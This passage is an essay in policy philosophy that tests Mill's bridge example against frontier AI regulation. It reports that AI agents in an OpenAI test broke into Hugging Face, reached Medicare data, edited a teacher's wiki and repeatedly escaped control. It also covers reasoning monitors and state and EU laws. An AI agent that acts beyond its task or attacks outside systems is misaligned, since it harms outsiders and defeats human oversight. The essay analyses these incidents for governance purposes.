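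Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

An Australian who disliked OpenAI's testing could cancel her ChatGPT subscription, but that would not protect Medicare. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that a customer harmed by an AI system can demand compensation, switch to a competitor or stop using such systems. The prospect of losing her gives the company some reason to be careful. But people who don't do business with the company have "no market leverage". Because the developer and its users keep the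 benefits while other people suffer many of the harms, Weil expects developers to spend too little on protecting outsiders.

Hugging Face could at least refuse OpenAI's business, but a high school teacher who had built a chemistry wiki had no such option. Agents made close to 30 edits to the wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks, according to Fortune (2026).

By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, but an organisation with a poorly protected website has not consented to unauthorised activity on it.

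These incidents show that AI tests have exposed outsiders to risks they never accepted, but not that a catastrophe is likely. In the cases described here, the agents copied code, read statistics and cluttered a wiki. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to reach something far more dangerous, do serious damage there and keep going when people tried to stop it. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. Some agents had refused to take part in the attack, though many others joined in after recognising that it was outside their task.

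One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is more pessimistic and calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". How severe a restriction the government may impose should depend on how likely something worse is and how bad it would be. But Mill's second maxim already applies, because the danger falls on other people.

### Wanting the test without wanting the disaster

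The bridge argument is that the company loses nothing if the government stops it, because the company does not want a catastrophe. The same reasoning would let the police stop every car on the road because no ordinary motorist wants to crash, even though motorists also want to get to work.

Stopping Mill's traveller takes nothing from him, because the bridge is sure to fall and he could not have crossed it anyway. A frontier company's test might instead have one chance in a thousand of seriously harming outsiders. In the other 999 cases the company gets what it wanted, perhaps a better product or a more accurate idea of what its model can do, and it loses that if the government forbids the test. OpenAI described its own slowdown after the Hugging Face attack as coming "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that it gave up something it wanted.

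Mill gives the advocate a better reason to treat the company's loss as minor. In *On Liberty* he says that bans on particular goods are objectionable because they infringe the liberty of the buyer, not that of the producer or seller. So a developer's freedom to sell a model is not the liberty he most wanted to protect. But a ban on release may burden a hospital that wants to use the model to find flaws in its own software. The bridge argument covers only what the developer desires, so it leaves out both the hospital and the people the model might harm.

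In his 1958 Oxford lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against coercing people in the name of what they really want. He accepted that a state may sometimes coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they understood it better. But he objected to the claim that this isn't coercion because the state is carrying out their own deeper will. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

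Mill's officer is fairly safe from this objection, because the traveller can confirm in one sentence that he does not want to fall. But if a minister orders a developer to abandon a training run, the engineers may say that they know the risk and want to continue. If the minister answers that they do not *really* want to, he can persuade himself that they lose nothing by the order. He then has no reason to look for a milder measure or set a date for reviewing the order. He would do better to admit that he is coercing them and explain whom he is protecting.

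### A company that writes its own warning

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model's capabilities are critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

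OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. By September 1 it had more evidence, and it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

"Cannot rule out" falls well short of "ascertained". Even the firmer finding in September concerned what Astra could do, and a model that can break into a power company will not necessarily do so. Mill would allow only a warning when a danger is not certain, and OpenAI had already published one itself, so the officer at the bridge would be telling the traveller what the traveller's own inspection had found.

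Outsiders sometimes know more than the developer. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20. If somebody at Hugging Face had traced the attack to OpenAI on July 12, and could have shut down the test from outside, OpenAI would probably have been grateful. During those days OpenAI was rather like Mill's traveller, unaware of a danger it would have wanted to avoid. But Hugging Face would not have needed to appeal to OpenAI's wishes to justify shutting down the test, because it had its own servers to defend.

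### What the mistake costs

If a government relied on soft paternalism to restrain OpenAI over Astra's cyber capabilities, the government's authority would end once the company understood the risk. A company that tested its models thoroughly and published the results would escape restraint sooner than one that never tested them. The careless company could also escape quickly, by reading the warning and saying that it understood.

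The company would then be the only judge of whether its reasons were good enough. OpenAI had a respectable reason for running ExploitGym, since it needed to know what its models could do in order to choose safeguards for them. If the only danger had been to OpenAI, nobody else could have forced it to reconsider. Because Hugging Face was in danger too, an authority may ask whether OpenAI could have learned the same things at less risk to others.

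OpenAI probably could have detected the problem before its agents breached Hugging Face. It already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. If running the models in a test costs $1 million, monitoring them adds about $200,000. A company might decide that this was too much to spend on protecting its own servers, but Hugging Face would want a say in that decision because it affects the safety of its servers too.

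The company, rather than an official, can weigh the risk against the benefit. Weil would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause than have regulators approve models in advance, partly because experts disagree so much about the danger. He also thinks courts consider too little in ordinary negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so it has to consider whether the activity is worth the risk. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, so the case for acting beforehand is stronger for harm on that scale.

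An executive can also object that the bridge argument is paternalistic, because his engineers understand the technology better than any official and can decide for themselves what risks to run. This would be a good objection to a law that protected engineers from their own models, but not to one that protected a teacher's wiki or Medicare.

Soft paternalism also can't explain why OpenAI should have told the Australian government sooner. A company that has put other people's systems at risk has a duty to tell them, because they may need to check for damage or change their passwords. A traveller who risks only his own life has no such duty to strangers. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

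California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in a case based on danger to others. IBTimes UK reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. According to the complaint, the company has acknowledged more than 80 occasions when agents it was testing escaped its control. These were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

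According to Inc. Russia, prosecutors believe that OpenAI knew about possible dangers and still failed to isolate its experimental systems properly. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. This alleged knowledge counts against OpenAI in the lawsuit, whereas in Mill's example, the officer loses the authority to hold someone back if that person knows the bridge is unsafe.

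### Can the analogy be rescued?

If a model caused a worldwide catastrophe, the developer's staff would suffer with everyone else. In that sense the developer is on the bridge, which gives its staff a strong reason to be careful. But the coach driver was on the bridge too, and he could not accept the risk for his passengers, so the staff cannot accept it for everyone else. A developer with 8,000 employees would make up about one in a million of the world's roughly eight billion people. Those employees also receive salaries and perhaps shares in return for the risk, while most other people get nothing comparable. Even within the company, a receptionist may have had no more say in the test than the teacher with the wiki.

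A better defence is that nobody fully understands the models. The company may have read every warning and still not know what it is risking, in which case soft paternalism might allow the state to keep restraining it. The Hugging Face investigation gives this some support. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data, and the investigators could not explain why so many agents stopped early on July 12.

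But a choice can be informed even when many facts are missing. A climber on an unmapped mountain knows that she has no map and can take that into account. OpenAI is likewise at least aware of the problem, since it has said that its ability to understand its models must stay ahead of their capabilities. The officer usually knows no more than the company does, so he cannot stop it just long enough to explain what it doesn't know. Feinberg's sliding standard might justify a long delay when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. But soft paternalism is supposed to be temporary, and the delay becomes a permanent ban if nobody can ever supply the missing knowledge.

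Ignorance is a much stronger reason for restriction when other people are exposed to the risk. A man who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded may not point it at his neighbour, even if nobody else knows either. An advocate of restriction who worries about how little anyone understands these models can therefore say so directly, without first arguing that the developer is confused about its own interests.

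The last defence rests on Mill's exception for people whose "excitement or absorption" keeps them from reflecting properly. Developers are racing one another, and perhaps they are so absorbed in the race that they can't act on the warnings they hear. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. He was writing about protecting a company's secrets from outsiders, not about agents escaping from tests. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security.

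But DePue says in the next sentence that moving fast is "more important" to these leaders than being secure. That is a priority, and people who are able to reflect can still have bad priorities. OpenAI also showed in August that it could stop, when it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards. It did this only after the attack, and the decision in June to let the test continue was a poor one, but a poor decision made under pressure does not show that the company was unable to reflect.

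"Can't" may instead mean that each developer would prefer a slower race but expects to lose its position if it slows down alone, like Dworkin's workers without a legal limit on their hours. Some developers have called for a slower pace, and a rule that bound every developer could give them what they want. This is a reasonable argument for such a rule, and it does not assume that anyone is too absorbed to think. But the developers might instead agree to keep racing, and Hugging Face would still not have accepted the risk.

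## Humanity as the traveller: can everyone consent together?

An advocate of restriction can still try to save the bridge example by changing who the traveller is. A developer's staff can't accept a risk on behalf of eight billion other people. But if a catastrophe would kill the staff along with everyone else, perhaps the traveller is humanity as a whole. On this view, everyone is on the bridge and nobody is beneath it, so the risk is self-regarding. Humanity doesn't want to fall, so turning it back takes away nothing it wants.

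In Mill's example, however, the officer and the traveller are different people. If humanity is the traveller, every minister, inspector and police officer is part of it, and nobody outside it is left to seize it. When a government orders a laboratory to stop training a model, some people are restraining others, and they need a reason that those others could not dismiss by saying that the matter is their own business.

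Treating humanity as one person could also help the companies more than their critics. Mill lets an informed adult take an uncertain risk. If humanity counts as one adult, a fair worldwide vote for rapid AI development would be the traveller's informed decision to cross, and the officer would have to allow it even if three billion people had voted no.

Mill distrusted this way of talking about a whole people. Early in his essay he points out that "self-government" means the government of each person by all the others, not by himself. In practice, the others are the majority, or those who get themselves accepted as the majority.

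### A town votes on a raft

Groups can accept risks together, like the coach passengers who stayed in their seats. In *On Liberty*, Mill lets people "regulate by mutual agreement" whatever concerns "no persons but themselves". He adds that this is straightforward while "the will of all the persons implicated" remains the same, so the agreement he describes is unanimous.

Suppose 1,000 people live on a sandbank in a river, and there is better land on the far shore. They could cross on a raft, but they would have to build it from the timber of every house. Anyone who stayed behind would have no shelter, so the raft must carry all 1,000. The builder thinks the raft has a 2% chance of breaking up midstream. They hold a fair vote, and 600 choose to cross.

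The 600 have accepted the risk for themselves. The other 400 heard the same figures and refused, so if the raft sets off with them aboard, they are like passengers whom the driver has woken but won't let off. Saunders's principle permits interference only to prevent harm that the sufferer has not consented to, so an officer may stop the raft to protect the 400.

Towns often bind outvoted minorities, for example when they raise taxes or build roads, and a fair vote may well be the best way for this town to decide. But although the vote gives the town a claim to authority over the 400, it doesn't mean they have consented, and the majority still owes them a reason for putting them in danger. It has a very good reason if the river will probably cover the sandbank next spring. In that case the 400 would also be endangering the 600 by making them stay, and no choice would have everybody's consent.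 If the majority merely wants bigger gardens, its reason is much worse, even if the vote count is the same.

Now suppose there is enough spare timber to leave 400 people's houses standing. The 600 may go. The 400 can tell them they are being foolish, but can't stop them for their own good. The vote no longer matters much because each person can follow his own decision. The 400 might still object if the 600 were taking the town's only doctor, or small children who cannot consent.

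Some AI research resembles this second crossing. If twenty engineers test a model on isolated computers, and the isolation works, they can decide among themselves whether to take the risk. But declining to use a chatbot does not protect anyone from a model that can break into other people's computers, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

Even a unanimous vote would leave difficulties because, as Mill notes, people's wills may change, and by then it could be too late to withdraw. If all 1,000 townspeople agreed to build a machine that nobody could later correct or switch off, they would give up their own later choices, much as Mill's voluntary slave does, and those of their unborn grandchildren. The parallel is loose, since most large inventions close off some choices for later generations and few amount to slavery. But it suggests that a single vote, however large, is a weak basis for an irreversible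 decision.

### The consent that public statements ask for

In October 2025, scientists, religious leaders, politicians and other public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, gives a stricter definition, describing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

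The signatories' first condition concerns the bridge, while their second concerns the people on it. Under the first, scientists must agree that the bridge is safe before anyone crosses. This puts the burden of proof on the traveller, whereas Mill's officer needs evidence that the bridge is unsafe. The signatories' rule would be harsh for someone risking only his own life, but it is more natural for a bus company, which risks its passengers' lives.

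The signatories do not say how much support would count as "strong", or which public would have to give it. The Institute published an American poll alongside the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's co-founder, said that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the Institute had, but its poll covered only Americans. His colleague Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure seems to count everyone who did not endorse the status quo, some of whom may have had no opinion.

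The poll is good evidence that many people have not agreed to the risk. For Mill's purposes, though, opponents of superintelligence don't need to be a majority. If 64% had been in favour, the other 36% would still have been like the 400 on the raft. Public support can give a decision political legitimacy, but it can't make a risk self-regarding. One signatory, explaining his decision in *The perpetual technological cage*, goes further than the Statement and calls for a global consensus, because without one everybody would share the risks but not the benefits.

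The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which AI company employees published on July 28, 2026, is much more cautious. Its text appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories, 1,224 of them by the next day, warn that automated AI research may speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results, and they think industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. They also do not make their own work conditional on anybody's agreement.

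OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but the signatories made up about 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its laboratory DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. These figures are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, raised the subject of consent in a separate comment. He wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI, and thinks this is impossible unless the public has far more information about what companies are training and using internally.

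Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation. But he would have development continue while the public deliberates, whereas the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence say public support has to come first.

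Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that choice with Amodei or his industry. He grants that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mill has a similar worry. He thinks people should be free to advise one another to do whatever they are free to do, but he finds the case doubtful when the adviser makes money from the advice. On this view, AI companies may take part in the public debate, and they may even be right, but the public should remember their financial interest.

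### Developers who ask for a limit

Executives can ask for rules that would slow them down without asking the state to protect them from themselves. Mill explains why in *Principles of Political Economy* (book V, chapter XI). He imagines factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, because they would earn as much or nearly as much. No worker can get this result alone. If he stops after nine hours while the others work ten, he will lose his job or a tenth of his wages.

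A voluntary agreement would not solve the problem unless public opinion enforced it as strictly as a law. Once nearly everyone stopped at nine hours, anyone who worked a tenth hour would get both the benefits of the agreement and an extra hour's pay. The more workers kept to the agreement, the more each would gain by breaking it. Mill concludes that the law may sometimes have to give effect to people's judgment about their own interests, rather than overrule it. He used the nine-hour day to illustrate this principle and was not campaigning for it. Dworkin's example of the forty-hour week works the same way.

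The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" describe their companies in much the same terms, with each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A law that holds such companies to a common limit isn't paternalist toward them, because they want the interference, provided that it applies to their rivals too.

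This covers only companies that want the limit, and only the limit they want. The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down, so a law that set a speed tomorrow would go beyond their request. Amodei does want a slower pace, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he adds speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also expects great benefits from AI and thinks companies can build it safely. Only the fear resembles the worker's problem, because a worker who would go on working ten hours even if everybody else stopped doesn't want a shorter day. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reasonably asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party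 joined it.

Other companies may not want any limit. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei favouring regulation partly because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The state would be overruling those companies' judgment rather than carrying it out. If it did so to protect other people, this would not be paternalism, but it would still be coercion, and the government would have to justify it as such.

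Relying on what developers want has a more serious problem. Two bakers might both like to charge double for bread, but each fears losing customers to the other by doing it alone. A law fixing the higher price would give effect to their judgment about their own interests, exactly as the nine-hour law does for the workers, but it would also make them a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made this accusation against the pacing proposal. The columnist adds that large companies can easily afford the fixed cost of audits, while start-ups cannot.

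Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a pacing agreement may look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which could breach the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Existing exemptions protect such agreements only partly. AI developers may therefore need a law that makes their agreement legal, whereas Mill's workers needed one to enforce theirs.

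Mill favoured leaving producers free because buyers could buy elsewhere, and a limit on every producer weakens that check. The developers' request can show that a common limit doesn't wrong them, but the limit may still be unfair to their customers. To justify it, a government has to point to people like the teacher with the wiki, and check that the rules protect them rather than the companies' profits. One check is whether injured outsiders can still sue. The Townhall columnist complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability. In November Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with it should not shield a company from claims. This answers that complaint, though not the one about start-ups.

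### Paying for the risk in advance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that even strict libertarians can object to what AI developers are doing without making an exception to their principles.

Soares begins with a factory whose lead dust threatens the neighbours' children. A libertarian may say that the owner can run the factory if he pays for the damage, which gives him a reason to contain the dust or use another metal. But an owner might cause more damage than he can pay for. Insurance deals with this. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times larger than their means, they can pool their money to cover whoever is unlucky. Soares regards taking such a risk without cover as a kind of theft, because the person who takes it keeps the profit if it goes well and leaves his neighbours with the loss if it doesn't.

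Ordinary insurance pays after the accident, which is no use if the accident kills everyone. Soares therefore says developers should pay beforehand, directly to each person whose life they risk. He calls this "apocalypse insurance" and thinks an honest price would be far more than the companies could afford. Until they can pay it, a libertarian may tell them to stop, just as he would tell a thief. This addresses the weakness in Weil's liability scheme, which is that a company could not pay for a worldwide disaster afterwards, by requiring it to pay first.

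Readers who replied to Soares raised many objections to the idea. Several doubted that anyone could set the price, because there are no past apocalypses from which to calculate a rate and experts disagree enormously. One reader tried anyway, using a forecast of a 0.38% risk before 2100. He valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, left out the value of human lives, and spread the payments over 77 years. The result was about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12.50 for each of eight billion people.

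Some people would gladly take $12.50 a year for a risk they consider imaginary, while others wouldn't accept any sum. Another reader observed that one very rich person could make the whole scheme impossible by refusing every offer. Better forecasts would not remove this difficulty with Soares's proposal. If each person has to accept the payment, everyone on earth has a veto. If companies may pay people who have refused, the payment may be fair compensation, but those people, like the 400 townspeople on the raft, still haven't consented to the risk.

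Another objection was that a developer could pay with promises. If it expected to control much of the future economy, it could offer humanity an extra 1% of it, which would seem like an enormous sum, and carry on as before. Others asked who would collect the money, if not a body that amounted to a state.

The objection closest to Mill was that officials could abuse the principle. Almost anything imposes some supposed risk on other people, and a zealot might demand payment from his gay neighbours because he expects God to punish the whole city. One reply was that the neighbours could dispute the zealot's causal claim, and courts would have to judge such disputes on the evidence. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of prediction. A court that charges a company before anything has gone wrong is punishing it for harm that is only predicted, using the preventive power that Mill most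 distrusted.

Soares did not claim to have a workable policy. He expected no country to adopt one, and he favours a worldwide halt that states would enforce. His argument does establish the more modest point that someone who objects to a stranger gambling with his life need not want the state to run everyone's affairs.

Responding to "Pacing the Frontier", Soares also compared AI to a bridge. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%, and that if experts disagreed like this about a bridge, it would be "closed immediately". A public bridge probably would be, but the authority closing it would be protecting everyone who might rely on it, including the coach passengers asleep in their seats, rather than helping one traveller get what he really wants.

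### Aeroplanes and patients

If nobody may risk another person's life without permission, it is hard to see how anyone could fly an aeroplane. Every airliner has a tiny chance of falling on the people below, and no airline has asked them. One person who disliked the noise could close a route by refusing. Soares mentions aviation and suggests that a strict libertarian might charge airlines a very small amount for the danger, but that person could refuse the money too.

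So consent can't be required for every risk. Mill never says it is, since he doesn't think harm to others always justifies interference. If the people below haven't consented, the airline can't say that its flights are nobody else's business, and it has to show that the risk to them is small enough and the benefit large enough.

Aviation can meet that test fairly easily. The danger to any one person on the ground is tiny, and most people gain something from air travel or air freight. After a crash, investigators can look for the cause and airlines can change their procedures. Many uses of AI would pass for the same reasons. But an AI system that nobody could correct or shut down might leave no one able to learn from the mistake, so the comparison with aviation helps developers only if they can show that this outcome is extremely unlikely.

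Restrictions can also harm people who never agreed to them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, some patients who were never asked about a delay will die because of it.

A government that stops a developer does more than fail to save these patients from disease, because it prevents someone else from helping them. If the officer at the one-in-ten bridge held the doctor back all night, he could hardly tell her patient's family that he had only failed to act. These patients have a weaker claim than the doctor's patient in one respect, since the doctor knows how to treat him and the AI cures do not exist yet, although the catastrophe is also a prediction.

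Suppose a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths because treatments arrived later. A disaster that killed all eight billion people would kill 8,000 times as many. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. If the delay led to ten million deaths, the reduction would have to be more than one in 800. These thresholds are low, so even people with modest fears about AI may favour caution. But the delay has to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If developers wasted the year, or a less careful country used it to get ahead, the million patients would have died without making the disaster less likely.

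Nobody can measure a change of one in 8,000 in the chance of something that has never happened, so the arithmetic can't settle the question. It does give a government reason to choose restrictions that harm patients as little as possible. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence but keep developing controllable AI tools for particular problems in health and energy. That would avoid harming many patients, unless the cures they need depend on the most powerful general models, as the cures Amodei hopes for may. A woman with two years to live and a healthy man of thirty could then reasonably disagree about a one-year delay, and either one's choice would also affect other people.

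## Frontier AI laws: inspecting, warning and stopping

American lawmakers have so far avoided choosing between a dying patient who wants faster progress and a healthy man who would rather wait. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to assess their models and report on them, but none lets an official halt a model because it is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act does let the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a model off the market.

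An officer at a bridge can inspect it, warn people about it or stop them from crossing. Most duties and powers in these laws resemble one of these actions, and Mill's example supports some much better than others.

### Whom the laws protect

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property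 damage, in a single incident.

An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), repeats this definition almost word for word. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does too.

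The definition applies whether the victims work for the developer, buy from it or have never heard of it. Read literally, it would cover an escaped model that injured 51 of the company's own engineers, even if they had all accepted the risk. But strangers are the most likely victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and almost no one consents to murder or robbery. California's legislature also gives "protection of the public" as a reason for mandatory reporting. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he spoke of companies that "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

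The state laws do not count a fall in share value as property damage. If a model's failure cut its developer's market value by $20 billion and did no other damage, it would not be a catastrophe under them. This fits Mill's principle, since people who buy shares in an AI company accept that they may lose money. The laws also exclude harm from the federal government's lawful activity. That exclusion is harder to reconcile with Mill's principle, because bystanders have not consented to the harm.

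The night coach carries forty passengers and a driver, too few to meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties. On Mill's view, one sleeping passenger is enough to make the crossing a legitimate concern for others. The threshold only determines when these special duties apply, and all three states leave developers' duties under other laws in place.

The EU AI Act's test, "systemic risk", is broader. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition, which covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of victims. A model's wide reach doesn't necessarily harm anyone, but the rest of the definition is about the public.

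New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, as the Springfield Business Journal reported. The European Commission's power to restrict models has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Article 93* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

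| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2026, for the power to restrict models |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
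| Outside inspection | Not required | Not required | Annual audit of compliance | Evaluation by the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Power to keep a model off the market | None | Ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement | Ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

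### Inspecting

Mill's officer may use force only if somebody has already found the bridge unsafe, so the example depends on inspection. California leaves most of the inspecting to the developer. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it decides what capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and uses outside assessors. If it breaks its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so a company with lax ones can comply while learning very little about whether its models are dangerous.

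California also requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) and accompanying posts point out that a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing this risk less thoroughly. Similarly, a coach company that never examined its bridges would have no cracks to report.

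According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped this requirement, but Illinois has since adopted one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York.

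The Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

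The steamboat inspectors of 1852 had to test the boilers themselves. The Illinois auditor instead checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, which is like checking the coach company's maintenance log without looking at the bridge. If the company's own framework is weak, even an honest auditor could report full compliance while the model remained dangerous.

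The EU rules allow something closer to the boiler test, because the Commission can evaluate a model. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, says that independent experts should be able to carry out these evaluations for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Mill's bridge example is little help when a developer objects to an inspection. Inspecting a bridge doesn't burden the traveller, who doesn't own it, but a developer owns its model, and inspectors may see trade secrets or delay a release. Mill's remarks about dangerous trades justify inspection better, because he allows the law to impose precautions on employers who have not yet hurt anyone. An authority could therefore require tests without first showing that a particular model is unsafe, provided that the tests were useful enough to justify the burden.

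### What "ascertained to be unsafe" demands

Engineers can establish that a bridge fails on one crossing in a hundred without waiting for a coach to fall. They have then ascertained a risk, even though they do not know whether the bridge will fail tonight. So a sceptic cannot conclude that nobody has ascertained that frontier AI is unsafe just because no frontier model has caused a catastrophe. An authority does not need certainty to act, since Mill counts a probability of damage to others as a ground for interference.

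A frontier AI law needs more than a general impression that powerful models are dangerous. The threshold of 10^26 training operations is a rough way to choose which models to examine, as a county with few engineers might start with the bridges that carry the most traffic. Exceeding it does not show that a model can hurt anyone. The threshold may not stay useful for long, since LawAI expects models trained below it to outperform today's best. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

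A test of what a model can do measures only part of the danger it poses. Suppose independent evaluators let a model attack a realistic copy of a hospital's network 200 times, and it breaks in 60 times. They have ascertained that the model can break in, with a success rate of 30%. To judge how much danger patients are in, an official also needs to know who will have access to the model and how well its guardrails work. If the guardrails stopped 99% of 1,000 malicious attempts and 30% of the rest succeeded, there would still be about three break-ins. These figures are invented, but they show why a company can't answer a finding about capability merely by saying that most attacks would fail.

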